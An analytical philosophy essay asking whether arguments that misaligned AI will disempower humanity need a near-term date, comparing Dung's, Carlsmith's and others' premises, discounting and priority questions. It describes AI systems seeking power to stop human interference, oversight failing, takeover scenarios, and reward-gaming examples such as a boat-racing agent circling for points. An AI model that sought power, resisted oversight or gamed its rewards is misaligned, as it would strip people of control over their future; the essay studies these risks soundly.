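# Do arguments that AI will disempower humanity need a near-term date?

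## The arguments and the dates in them

Several philosophers and AI researchers argue that AI could permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Their core reasoning is much the same. People will learn to build AI systems that outperform humans at the tasks that bring power, and commercial and military competition will push them to do it. Some of these systems will have goals that nobody intended, and preventing humans from interfering would help achieve most such goals.

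The conclusion varies between versions of the argument. In some, it is that AI will disempower humanity by a stated year, such as 2070 or 2100. In others, it is that AI will do so at some point, or if anybody ever builds a sufficiently capable system.

A reader who accepts the version with the 2100 date should expect children alive today to be among those affected, while one who accepts only the open-ended version may expect disempowerment in ten years or in a thousand. The two versions also face different objections. If a critic showed that the necessary kind of AI is two centuries away, the claim about 2100 would be false, but the open-ended claim would be unaffected. This raises the question of what the date contributes, and whether the case for concern would be weaker without it.

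### The basic terms

*Disempowerment* means a permanent state in which humanity cannot determine its own future. This definition is from the philosopher Leonard Dung, who published one of the two dated arguments below in 2024. Extinction is one form of disempowerment, and Dung thinks it is the most likely one. In the other forms, humans survive in roughly the position of chimpanzees today, where others decide how they live and their own wishes have no influence. The definition requires AI systems to actually run human lives, not just to be able to.

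An AI system is *misaligned* if it does not try to do what its designers want it to do.

The term *APS system* comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The letters stand for three properties:

- advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion;
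- agentic planning: the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world;
- strategic awareness: that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, makes plans but is not an APS system, because it models only the game.

*Arrival probability* is the probability that the relevant kind of AI exists by a given year. *Conditional risk* is the probability that such AI disempowers humanity if it arrives. Suppose one person puts the arrival probability by 2100 at 90% and the conditional risk at 10%, while another puts the arrival probability at 10% and the conditional risk at 90%. Both think there is a 9% chance that AI developed this century will disempower humanity, the first because they doubt that such AI would do so and the second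 because they doubt that it will exist by 2100.

### Dung's argument: "by 2100"

Dung's argument has five premises. In shortened form, with every occurrence of the date in bold, they run:

1. **By 2100**, humanity is capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI **by 2100**, someone will build it **by 2100**.
3. If someone builds such AI **by 2100**, someone will build a misaligned version **by 2100**.
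4. If someone builds a misaligned version **by 2100**, then **by 2100** someone will build one that also tries to disempower humanity.
5. If someone builds AI **by 2100** that is misaligned, capable of disempowering humanity and trying to, it will permanently disempower humanity **by 2100**.

Conclusion: AI will permanently disempower humanity **by 2100**.

The year 2100 appears nine times in the premises and once in the conclusion. It is repeated because each premise has to supply exactly what the next one assumes. If premise 2 were only that someone will eventually build such AI, we could not apply premise 3, which is about AI that exists by 2100. The argument is still valid if the date is removed everywhere. It is also valid if only premise 1 keeps the date and the conclusion is undated, since whatever is possible by 2100 is possible at some time. But an argument with an undated first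 premise cannot reach a dated conclusion.

Dung uses "capable" in a strong sense, meaning that an AI capable of disempowering humanity would succeed if it tried. He compares this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is capable of beating an ordinary player because he would win if he wanted to. Dung also considers, but does not use, a weaker sense in which an AI is capable if it has a non-negligible chance of success. He needs the strong sense because he wants to conclude that AI will disempower humanity, and a mere chance of success would not support that conclusion.

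Without its date, premise 5 is a tautology: if an AI would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried, and it does try, then it will succeed. With the date, the premise can be false. For example, a developer might finish the system in 2099, the system might start trying at once, and humanity might lose control in 2101. Premises 1 to 4 would then all be true, but the conclusion would be false.

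Dung acknowledges the gap but thinks the case is implausible. He argues that the reasons for expecting such AI at all also suggest that it will arrive well before 2100 and act quickly. He adds that a takeover shortly after 2100 would contradict the wording of his argument but not affect its point. This is a fair reply, but it replaces a claim that is true by definition with a forecast of how early the AI will arrive and how fast it will win. A reader who expects a slow loss of control over several decades can accept the other four premises and still reject the fifth.

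Premise 3 has a similar gap. The first AI system able to disempower humanity could be an aligned one built in 2098, and the first misaligned one might not exist until 2103. Premise 2 avoids the problem only because of how Dung defines humanity's capability. Under that definition, humanity is capable of building something by 2100 if it will exist by then, given enough effort to build it and little enough effort to stop it.

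### Carlsmith's argument: "by 2070"

Carlsmith writes his date once, at the head of a list, where it governs everything below it. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy.
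4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the list to criticise it, keeping "by 2070" but turning each premise into a free-standing claim. If the technology arrives late, several of these free-standing premises are false together, because APS systems cannot do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 if there are none. In Carlsmith's original, most of the doubt about timing is in premise 1, and the other premises are about what happens once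 people can build the systems. Those later premises still carry some of that doubt, because if APS systems become feasible in 2068, two years are left for deployment, damage and takeover.

Only some objections to the argument depend on its date. Thorstad notes that critics can resist the argument by denying that anyone could build powerful enough systems by 2070. His own objection is that nobody has shown that a wide range of AI agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Changing the date to 2170 would not affect the strength of that objection.

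The dates in the two arguments are also attached to different events. Dung's first premise concerns AI that would win a contest with humanity. Carlsmith's APS systems need not be able to win one, because he deliberately sets his threshold low enough to include systems that might pose little threat, even in large numbers. His premise 5 covers whether they could take over, which he does not treat as certain. A power-seeking system would need computing resources, money and a way to hide its actions, and humans would have other AI systems to help them. A reader who thinks that humanity would usually win such a contest must reject Dung's first premise, but can accept Carlsmith's first and reject his fifth. A probability that AI will arrive by 2070 or 2100 therefore means little unless we know which kind of AI it refers to.

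### Why 2100, and why 2070

Neither author chose his year because forecasts pointed to it. Dung says he could have used another. A later year would make the argument more plausible. For his first premise and his conclusion, this follows logically, because anything that has happened by 2100 has also happened by 2150. An earlier year would make the conclusion more radical and more important in practice. He settled on 2100 as a compromise, late enough for the first premise to be believable and early enough that children born now would probably live to see the outcome.

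The year does affect the evidence he can use, though. He points out that more time remains until 2100 than has passed since the field of AI began in 1956. He also relies on a projection by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the computing power available to train the largest models will grow by roughly ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100. Both pieces of evidence would be much weaker if the year in the premise were 2040.

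Carlsmith set a date for a more personal reason. He wanted to keep vividly in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see his claims confirmed or refuted, though he adds that the main arguments do not require any particular period. The date also makes his six claims testable as a set, since they cannot all have been true if humans are still in charge in 2071. The claim that AI will disempower humanity at some point cannot be refuted this way, because it has no deadline.

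### Arguments without a year

Some arguments give a vague date instead of a specific year. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, gives a version of Carlsmith's argument in which sufficiently capable systems arrive "in the not-too-distant future". This phrase conveys urgency but sets no date by which the prediction would have failed. A more detailed breakdown lists timelines as a separate precondition, next to capabilities, goal-directedness and situational awareness (a system's knowledge that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use). Listing timelines separately makes it easy to see what the argument would lose without the date.

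*Artificial Intelligence*, a survey article for philosophers by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, builds the case from four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could end in catastrophe, and why people would deploy such systems anyway. None of the answers requires a specific year. Forecasts appear in a footnote to the word "soon" in the introduction.

*AI Survival Stories*, a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives an even shorter argument. Its premises are that AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful, and that if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues explain that they are considering a possible failure of alignment over thousands of years.

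A horizon that long changes the risk from dangerous systems once they exist, as well as the probability that they arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that once they exist there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing control of them, and that the years are independent. The risk is then about 5% over fifty years and about 63% over a thousand. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous a system is in any given year and still disagree widely about whether it will disempower humanity, because they have different periods in mind.

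An even weaker version does not claim that anything will happen. The post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) introduces a paper from the philosophy journal *Ratio* and reconstructs the argument from two premises: superintelligent AI is possible and would be beyond human control, and almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. It follows that a superintelligence could have a goal at odds with human existence, which could be true even if nobody ever builds one.

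### Three forms of claim

Leaving bare possibility aside, these arguments support claims of three forms:

- a prediction: AI will disempower humanity by year T;
- a claim about chances: there is a real chance that AI will disempower humanity by year T;
- a conditional: AI will disempower humanity if anyone ever builds AI of the relevant kind.

Dung words his conclusion as a prediction, but he says it is natural to read the argument in terms of probability, and he invites readers to judge how likely each premise is. The probability that all five premises are true is then a minimum for the probability of the conclusion, because there are other routes to the same outcome. Somebody might, for instance, build an AI to attack humanity. Carlsmith makes a claim about probability, with an estimate for 2070 that he first put at about 5% and raised in 2022 to above 10%. The second premise of *AI Survival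 Stories* is a conditional.

People can consistently accept one of these claims and reject another. Someone may be convinced that superintelligent AI would be fatal but that nobody will build it for five hundred years. That person accepts the conditional but thinks disempowerment by 2100 is very unlikely. Someone else may think such AI is nearly certain to arrive by 2060 and put the conditional risk at one in five. That implies a real chance of disempowerment this century, but one in five is far too low for that person to accept the conditional. Moving from the conditional to a prediction for 2100 requires a further premise about when the AI will arrive, and some reason to think it would act before the century ends.

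### What a date might contribute

A date might matter to an argument of this kind in five ways. The argument might need a date for *validity*, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. A date might change the *probability* of the conclusion, since disempowerment by 2070 cannot be more likely than disempowerment by 2100, or than disempowerment at any time. It might establish *urgency*, meaning how much people lose by acting later instead of now. It might settle *priority*, meaning how the risk ranks against other claims on the same attention and money. And it might change *political tractability*, meaning how far anyone can move governments and publics to act on the risk.

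## The view that no date is needed

Although his list begins with a year, Carlsmith writes that his main arguments do not depend on anyone building such systems "within any particular period of time". They start from the limits of the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull and relies on neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Computers have none of these limits. He therefore expects that people will eventually be able to build agents that match or exceed humans at planning, learning and communicating, unless a catastrophe, a deliberate choice or some other disruption stops scientific progress. He thinks creating agents much more intelligent than humans would be dangerous whenever it happened, and that much the same is true of new biological agents.

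Carlsmith makes this claim about the case for the risk and does not extend it to what anyone should do. In the same list of preliminaries, he sets aside which interventions are available now and how they compare with work on other problems. His remark therefore bears on the argument's validity and the probability of the risk, but does not settle urgency, priority or political tractability.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a similar position in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote in the preface that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough in AI is close, or that anyone can predict precisely when it will come. He thought it somewhat likely to come this century, but was not sure. The first couple of chapters discuss timing, and most of the others discuss what might happen after the breakthrough: how fast AI might improve itself, what a superintelligence could do and how people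 might control it. That reasoning would be much the same whether the breakthrough came in 2030 or 2300.

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is a conditional with no date. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they consider it an easy call that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They consider the date a hard call, and in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, they say that they do not claim to be able to make it. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote a letter in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons but could not have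 predicted that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

The comparison shows that a warning need not name a year. But nobody would have had much reason to act on Szilard's warning in 1939 if the bomb had been a thousand years off. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to react soon, and their case for that also relies on the claim that nobody can rule out superintelligence arriving early. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* goes further and reports that the institute's researchers would not be surprised by superintelligence within two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away.

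The book's claim is also narrower than its title. Lawfare quotes the full sentence, which covers only a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with something like the present understanding of AI. Soares gave the same two conditions on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Both conditions tie the claim to the present without setting a date. A reader can accept the claim and still expect people in 2200, with other techniques and a better understanding, to build a superintelligence safely.

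Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, does use a time limit, though a loose one. The philosopher David Chalmers argues there that superintelligence will arrive. He does not argue that it will disempower humanity, although he counts the end of the human race among the dangers. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are roughly these:

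1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research, that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

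Earlier writers had predicted dates only decades away. The statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000, and Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021. Chalmers says that moving from decades to centuries makes the prediction conservative while keeping it near enough to be interesting. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, and he put its probability before 2100 at over one half.

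Chalmers's long time limit helped him answer Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher who objected that existing AI is a long way from human level. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers says this may cast doubt on claims about years, and perhaps decades, but casts little doubt on a claim about centuries. His main route to AI is brain emulation, which means simulating a brain in enough detail to roughly reproduce how it makes a person behave. He allows until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another century for the remaining internal structure, and one more for the body and its surroundings. This supports the view that an argument can do without a near date, but it does not show that an argument can do without any date.

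*AI Survival Stories* comes closest to the view that no date is needed. Its premises are undated and it considers a period of a few thousand years, although Cappelen and colleagues think the problems they raise could also apply to shorter periods.

### Removing the date from Dung's premises

Anyone who accepts Dung's first premise with its date must also accept it without one. His other four premises are conditionals, and removing the date from a conditional changes both halves. Suppose the technology becomes available in 2300 and nobody ever builds it. That would refute the undated version of his second premise, but not the dated version, which is only about technology available by 2100. The effect therefore differs from premise to premise:

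1. *Humanity will at some time be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.* This is easier to accept. A critic now has to argue that such AI will never be possible, or that human civilisation will collapse first.
2. *If humanity is ever capable of building such AI, someone will build it.* This is probably easier too, because a single lapse in restraint, in any century, is enough to make it true. The support for it is less direct, though. Competition between today's companies and governments tells us little about how societies will behave in 2500.
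3. *If someone builds such AI, someone will build a misaligned version.* This premise loses the most support. More builders and more attempts make at least one failure likelier. But much of the evidence that alignment is hard comes from present training methods, and people who build their first such system in 2400 may have had centuries to work on the problem.
4. *If someone builds a misaligned version, someone will build one that also tries to disempower humanity.* This is almost unchanged. The main reason to believe it is that power helps with most goals, and that reason never depended on a date.
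5. *If someone builds AI that is misaligned, capable of disempowering humanity and trying to, it will do so.* This becomes true by definition.

The date therefore makes premises 1, 2 and 5 harder to defend, but it lets Dung support premise 3 with evidence from current systems.

### Whether "eventually" is too weak

An undated conclusion can be nearly certain and still imply very little about this century. Suppose AI has a 0.2% chance of disempowering humanity in each year that it has not already done so. The chance that humanity avoids this for *n* years is 0.998ⁿ, so the chance of disempowerment within *n* years is 1 − 0.998ⁿ. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, this comes to about 14%. It passes 50% after about 350 years and reaches about 86% after 1,000.

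Other patterns of risk give the same figure for 1,000 years but very different ones for this century:

| Chance of disempowerment each year | By 2100 | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% throughout | 14% | 86% |
| None for a century, then 0.22% | 0% | 86% |
| 5% until 2065, then none | 86% | 86% |

Someone who believes only that AI will probably disempower humanity within a thousand years could accept any of these rows. Hardly anyone alive today will see it happen if there is no risk for a century, but a large share of people alive today probably will if the risk is 5% a year until 2065.

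The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection, that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to AI++ by themselves. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored "the crucial temporal element". IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which might produce the equivalent of AI+ but nothing like the gap between a human and a mouse. Chalmers could not have defended the importance of his conclusion this way if he had written "eventually" instead of "before long".

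Hanson's point is a weaker objection to a claim about disempowerment. Rising IQ scores would not take control away from humanity, so the claim that AI eventually will is not trivial. Its only problem is that it lacks a date.

People who think future lives matter as much as present ones can reply that the date makes little difference to the size of the loss. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, and nearly all of that potential may lie beyond the next few centuries. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a delay from 2100 to 2500 would save four hundred of them, or 0.04%. On this view, an 86% chance of disempowerment within a thousand years is terrible whichever row of the table is correct.

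This is a good reply for those who share its ethical assumption. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive will be concerned about the risk by 2100 and much less about the risk after that. The reply also leaves open whether anyone can usefully act now. A person who expects no risk for a century could agree that the loss would be immense and still prefer to leave the problem to later generations, who will know more about the systems.

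### Whether evidence from today's systems carries over

Carlsmith concedes that timelines can affect how much evidence present-day systems and conditions provide about future risks. A system that researchers train today and watch misbehave will probably have a good deal in common with dangerous systems that arrive in 2035, but it may have almost nothing in common with ones that arrive in 2300.

This worry applies to much of the concrete evidence for misalignment. Bales and colleagues take their examples from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good results and leave it to learn how to get them. In one case, developers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles and collect points instead of winning the race. In another, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned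 to collect shields, and kept collecting them even where there were no monsters. A future developer who could write goals directly into a system might face neither problem in this form.

But the age of the evidence matters less than whether developers still use the same techniques. They could switch soon, and the evidence would then be out of date even if dangerous AI arrived early. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the risk isn't remote just because AI needs a new approach, since artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what humans can) could still arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s. MIRI also leaves open whether superintelligence will come from methods that resemble today's language models. A late arrival weakens the evidence mainly because it gives techniques, and the companies and governments that use them,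 more time to change.

One reply is that the central argument for concern does not come from experiments. Carlsmith hypothesizes that sufficiently strategic and intelligent agents will by default have incentives to gain and keep power, because power helps them pursue their objectives. He states this without mentioning any method of building them. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or buy computing power, however its developers had built it.

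The reply works for only part of the argument. Power may be useful for a wide variety of goals, but the argument depends on whether it is useful for the goals that real systems will have. Bales and colleagues take this point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expects human intentions, technological limits and training procedures to constrain those goals. If they do, the general claim about power could be true but irrelevant. To find out, we would need to know how people will build the systems, and we know less about that the further away their arrival is.

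The argument also assumes that future systems will have goals. Eric Drexler, another AI researcher, argues that people could build advanced AI that has none in the relevant sense. Carlsmith answers that systems with goals are very useful for complex tasks, so developers may build them deliberately, and that training may also produce them unintentionally. The point about deliberate design would apply to almost any technique, since it depends on what people want from AI, while the point about training depends more on the technique used.

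Finally, the argument from power does not show that developers will get the goals wrong. The boat and the shields were evidence about that. The much older story of King Midas illustrates, without an experiment, how such a mistake could happen. Midas got exactly what he wished for, and a very capable AI might carry out an instruction just as literally. But the story does not show how often developers would make this mistake after another two centuries of practice.

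Without a date, we still have a reason to think that many misaligned agents would seek power, but much less evidence that people will build misaligned agents. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by limiting their claim to AI built with techniques and understanding like today's, so it does not cover every superintelligence that anyone might build.

### What survival requires without a deadline

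Removing the date also makes the optimist's task harder. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues observe that denying any one of Dung's premises produces a story in which humanity survives. Such a story needs to hold only until 2100 if the date is kept, but without the date it has to hold for as long as humanity might otherwise last, or at least for the few thousand years they consider.

They describe four kinds of survival story. In a *technical plateau*, the science is too difficult for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. In *alignment* stories, such AI exists but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity. In *oversight* stories, some of these AI systems do have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

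People who expect AI progress to plateau sometimes argue that larger language models will not learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written data to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these obstacles may matter more over the next few decades than over millennia. Even if they could be good reasons to doubt a prediction for 2040, they give little reason to think that nobody will ever find another method.

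A ban would have to last for thousands of years, and in all that time the parties could have no sufficient reason to abandon it. A ban on anything more powerful than today's systems would have no sharp boundary. Stricter versions could outlaw machine learning altogether, or even programming languages. Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents might persuade governments to agree on a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build. But they note that none of these precedents has held back a technology for a thousand years.

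To see how confident an optimist has to be, they consider someone who puts the chance of survival through either kind of plateau at no more than 80%. That leaves at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will emerge. To keep the overall risk of destruction below 5%, this person must think that alignment or oversight would then have at least a 75% chance of succeeding.

Even the 80% is hard to achieve over a long period. Suppose a ban is in place and has the same chance of collapsing every year. An 80% chance of lasting until 2100 requires a yearly chance of collapse of at most 1 in 330, and an 80% chance of lasting 3,000 years requires at most about 1 in 13,000.

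Survival also becomes less likely over time in the stories in which powerful AI exists. If the first such systems were harmless and left Earth, AI companies would try to build others that they could use. Oversight relies on human supervisors, shutdown switches and regulations, all of which can fail, and small risks of failure accumulate over thousands of years unless they are perfectly correlated. Cappelen and colleagues also expect safety techniques to fall behind new capabilities from time to time, and enough of these dangerous periods would make destruction likely even if AI were safe most of the time.

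The risk does not accumulate in this way if humanity can become permanently safe. Suppose that each year brings a 0.2% chance of disempowerment and a 0.8% chance that the risk ends for good, perhaps because aligned AI systems prevent anyone from building misaligned ones. Disempowerment then comes first in one case in five, so its probability never exceeds 20%, however long humanity lasts. About half of that risk, or 10%, falls before 2100. In the example with no route to permanent safety, the risk rose from 14% by 2100 to 86% within 1,000 years.

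How much more likely AI is to disempower humanity eventually than this century therefore depends partly on whether permanent safety is possible. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it is, because developers who have safe systems will keep trying to make them more powerful. This fairly describes how AI companies behave now. As a prediction about the next few thousand years, it is open to the same doubt as the evidence about misalignment, because developers in 2500 may have different incentives from today's.

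## The view that a date is needed to rank the risk against other concerns

Dung uses his date to argue that people have strong self-interested reasons to reduce the risk. If AI disempowers humanity by 2100, most children born today will live to see it. Because he thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, he concludes that misaligned AI would be one of their most likely causes of death.

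These reasons disappear if the date is late enough. A child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100, but would have to live to 124 to see 2150. If the date were 2200, hardly anyone alive today would have reason to fear for their own life.

Dung also gives moral reasons. Disempowerment would kill roughly eight billion people or do them some other very serious harm, and later generations would never exist or would live without power. If it happened later, the losses would be about as large, but the eight billion would be people not yet born. People disagree about how much such losses should count next to present harms.

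On this view, an undated risk cannot outrank present harms. Deepfake pornography and biased decision-making systems already hurt people, while the claim that AI will disempower humanity at some point could be true even if it hurts no one now alive. That claim would therefore do little to help a government decide whether to put a law on deepfakes ahead of research on controlling superintelligence.

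A date might settle how the risk ranks against other concerns, for several reasons. Some people give priority to those now alive, and some give less weight to a loss the later it comes. Governments and the public can also attend to only so many problems at once, so a distant problem may have to wait.

### Concern for people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) distinguishes a *person-affecting* ethical perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, from an *impersonal* one, which also considers everyone who might exist in future. Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people now alive at about 40 years. A catastrophe in 2046 would therefore affect most of them, one in 2100 would affect mainly today's children, and one in 2300 would not count at all from the person-affecting perspective.

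That last result depends on counting only people who exist now. A broader person-affecting view could include anyone who will ever live. On that view, the deaths of eight billion people in 2300 would be a terrible harm to them, but the loss of later generations who would never be born would not count. Someone who holds this view has much less need of a date to rank the risk.

If the date is near, concern for people alive today can be enough to justify a large effort. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the fact that US policymakers value an existing life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be worthwhile, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the scenarios in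 his model, Jones finds that spending should be at least 1% of GDP a year, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and he reports that many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

Both calculations contain a date. Spreading the same $100,000 per person over the 74 years to 2100 gives about 1.4% of GDP a year instead of 5%. Even this is too high, because many of the people counted would die of other causes first. If the danger began only in 2200, the method would justify spending almost nothing.

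A near date does not guarantee that AI risk ranks above other concerns, either. The forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimates that preventing nuclear war would cost $1,250 per life saved. It assumes a 40% chance of war over the next hundred years, 5 billion deaths if war comes, and a cost of $25 billion to remove one-hundredth of the risk.

Suppose, for comparison, that AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people over the same period, and that $25 billion would again remove one-hundredth of the risk. Saving a life would then cost $3,125. Someone who counted only these deaths would work on nuclear war first, even though it would usually leave survivors who could rebuild. The main reason to treat extinction as a special case is the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards, and those people are not counted under the narrow view.

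### Discounting

*Discounting* means giving a loss less weight the later it comes. At a yearly rate *r*, a loss *t* years away keeps 1/(1 + *r*)ᵗ of its weight. Bostrom treats 3% as a medium rate and 1.5% as a low one. Counting from 2026, a loss keeps the following share of its weight:

| Yearly rate | Loss in 2046 | Loss in 2100 | Loss in 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5% | 74% | 33% | 1.7% |
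| 3% | 55% | 11% | 0.03% |

At an annual discount rate of 3%, a catastrophe 20 years away counts for about five times as much as the same catastrophe 74 years away. At a rate of zero, the date makes no difference to how much the catastrophe counts.

A 10% chance that AI kills eight billion people has an expected loss of 800 million deaths. Discounted at 3% a year, that loss is equivalent to 443 million deaths today if the catastrophe comes in 2046, about 90 million if it comes in 2100, and about 243,000 if it comes in 2300. Bostrom reports that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, so a person who discounts at this rate would rank two days of ordinary deaths above a one-in-ten chance of extinction in 2300.

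The chance that a predicted catastrophe may never happen is not a reason to discount in this way, because the 10% already accounts for it and discounting would count it twice. Bostrom makes a similar point about his own model, which handles the chance of dying before a benefit arrives separately from the discount rate. The remaining reason to discount is what he calls *pure time preference*, caring less about something only because it happens later.

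People seem to have this preference about their own lives, but it is harder to defend between generations. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death in 2026 matters more than 3,000 deaths in 2300, although the people who die in 2300 would lose just as much. A reader who finds this unacceptable should use a much lower rate or none, and then cannot cite discounting as a reason to rank a distant risk low.

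### The longtermist reply

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2019), Greaves and MacAskill argue that in a wide class of decisions the best option is the one with the best effects on the very long-run future, even allowing for how uncertain those effects are. They base this on the size of that future, pointing out that there are 5,000 years of recorded history behind us and may be far more ahead.

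If future lives count as much as present ones, delaying a catastrophe by a few centuries barely reduces the loss, so an undated risk can outrank a present harm. Suppose the future could hold a thousand times as many people as are alive now. A 1% chance of losing them all would be ten times as bad as the certain death of everyone alive today, whether the catastrophe came in 2100 or 2500.

Someone who cares only about existing people, or who discounts the future at 3%, will reject this calculation at its first step, and no forecast about AI will settle the disagreement. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the argument also distinguishes a claim about which actions have the most value from a claim about what people ought to do. A reader could accept that protecting the distant future would do the most good and still deny that present people must make every sacrifice this might require.

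Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think the longtermist argument is unsuitable for democratic governments because it implies that they should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They argue that governments do not need it, since standard cost-benefit analysis already supports doing much more to prevent catastrophes. But this analysis requires an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is over a stated period, so a government that followed their advice would need a date even though the longtermist argument does not require one.

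The reply also assumes that humanity's loss of control would destroy most of the future's value. An asteroid that killed all complex life would do so, but an AI takeover might leave a civilisation behind. If its AI members were conscious and lived well, someone who cares equally about all conscious beings might consider the long-run loss much smaller. A longtermist who wants to rank AI first therefore needs a reason to expect the civilisation after a takeover to be much worse than a human one.

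Finally, a longtermist who expected dangerous AI only in 2300 might prefer investing money for later use to guiding the development of AI. *The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) lists both among the ways to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

### When delay also costs lives

Bostrom's 2026 paper shows that concern for people now alive can weigh against caution, even when dangerous AI is close. He considers only existing people and assumes that a successful superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which not playing is safe.

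His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

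This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

The 97% is the risk at which the average number of remaining years is equal either way, not a risk that people would find acceptable. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. His later models allow for this by giving extra years less value when a person already has many, which moves the best launch date somewhat later.

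The model also includes deaths but not loss of control. Bostrom says that an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence might be tolerable on his assumptions, because such a system might not kill everyone. A reader who thinks living permanently under AI control would itself be a catastrophe would need to add that harm to the model.

A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, when the system is safer. Waiting helps if safety research is reducing the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's model without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

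(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and *s* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *s* is about 0.105 and the formula gives about 19%. Someone facing a 50% risk should then wait a little over nine years, someone facing a 20% risk should wait about eight months, and someone facing a 10% risk should launch at once.

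Discounting at 3% lowers the threshold to about 15%, which lengthens the first two waits to about eleven years and two and a half years. The centuries of extra life after a successful launch count for less, so there is less reason to hurry. But Bostrom finds that the effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

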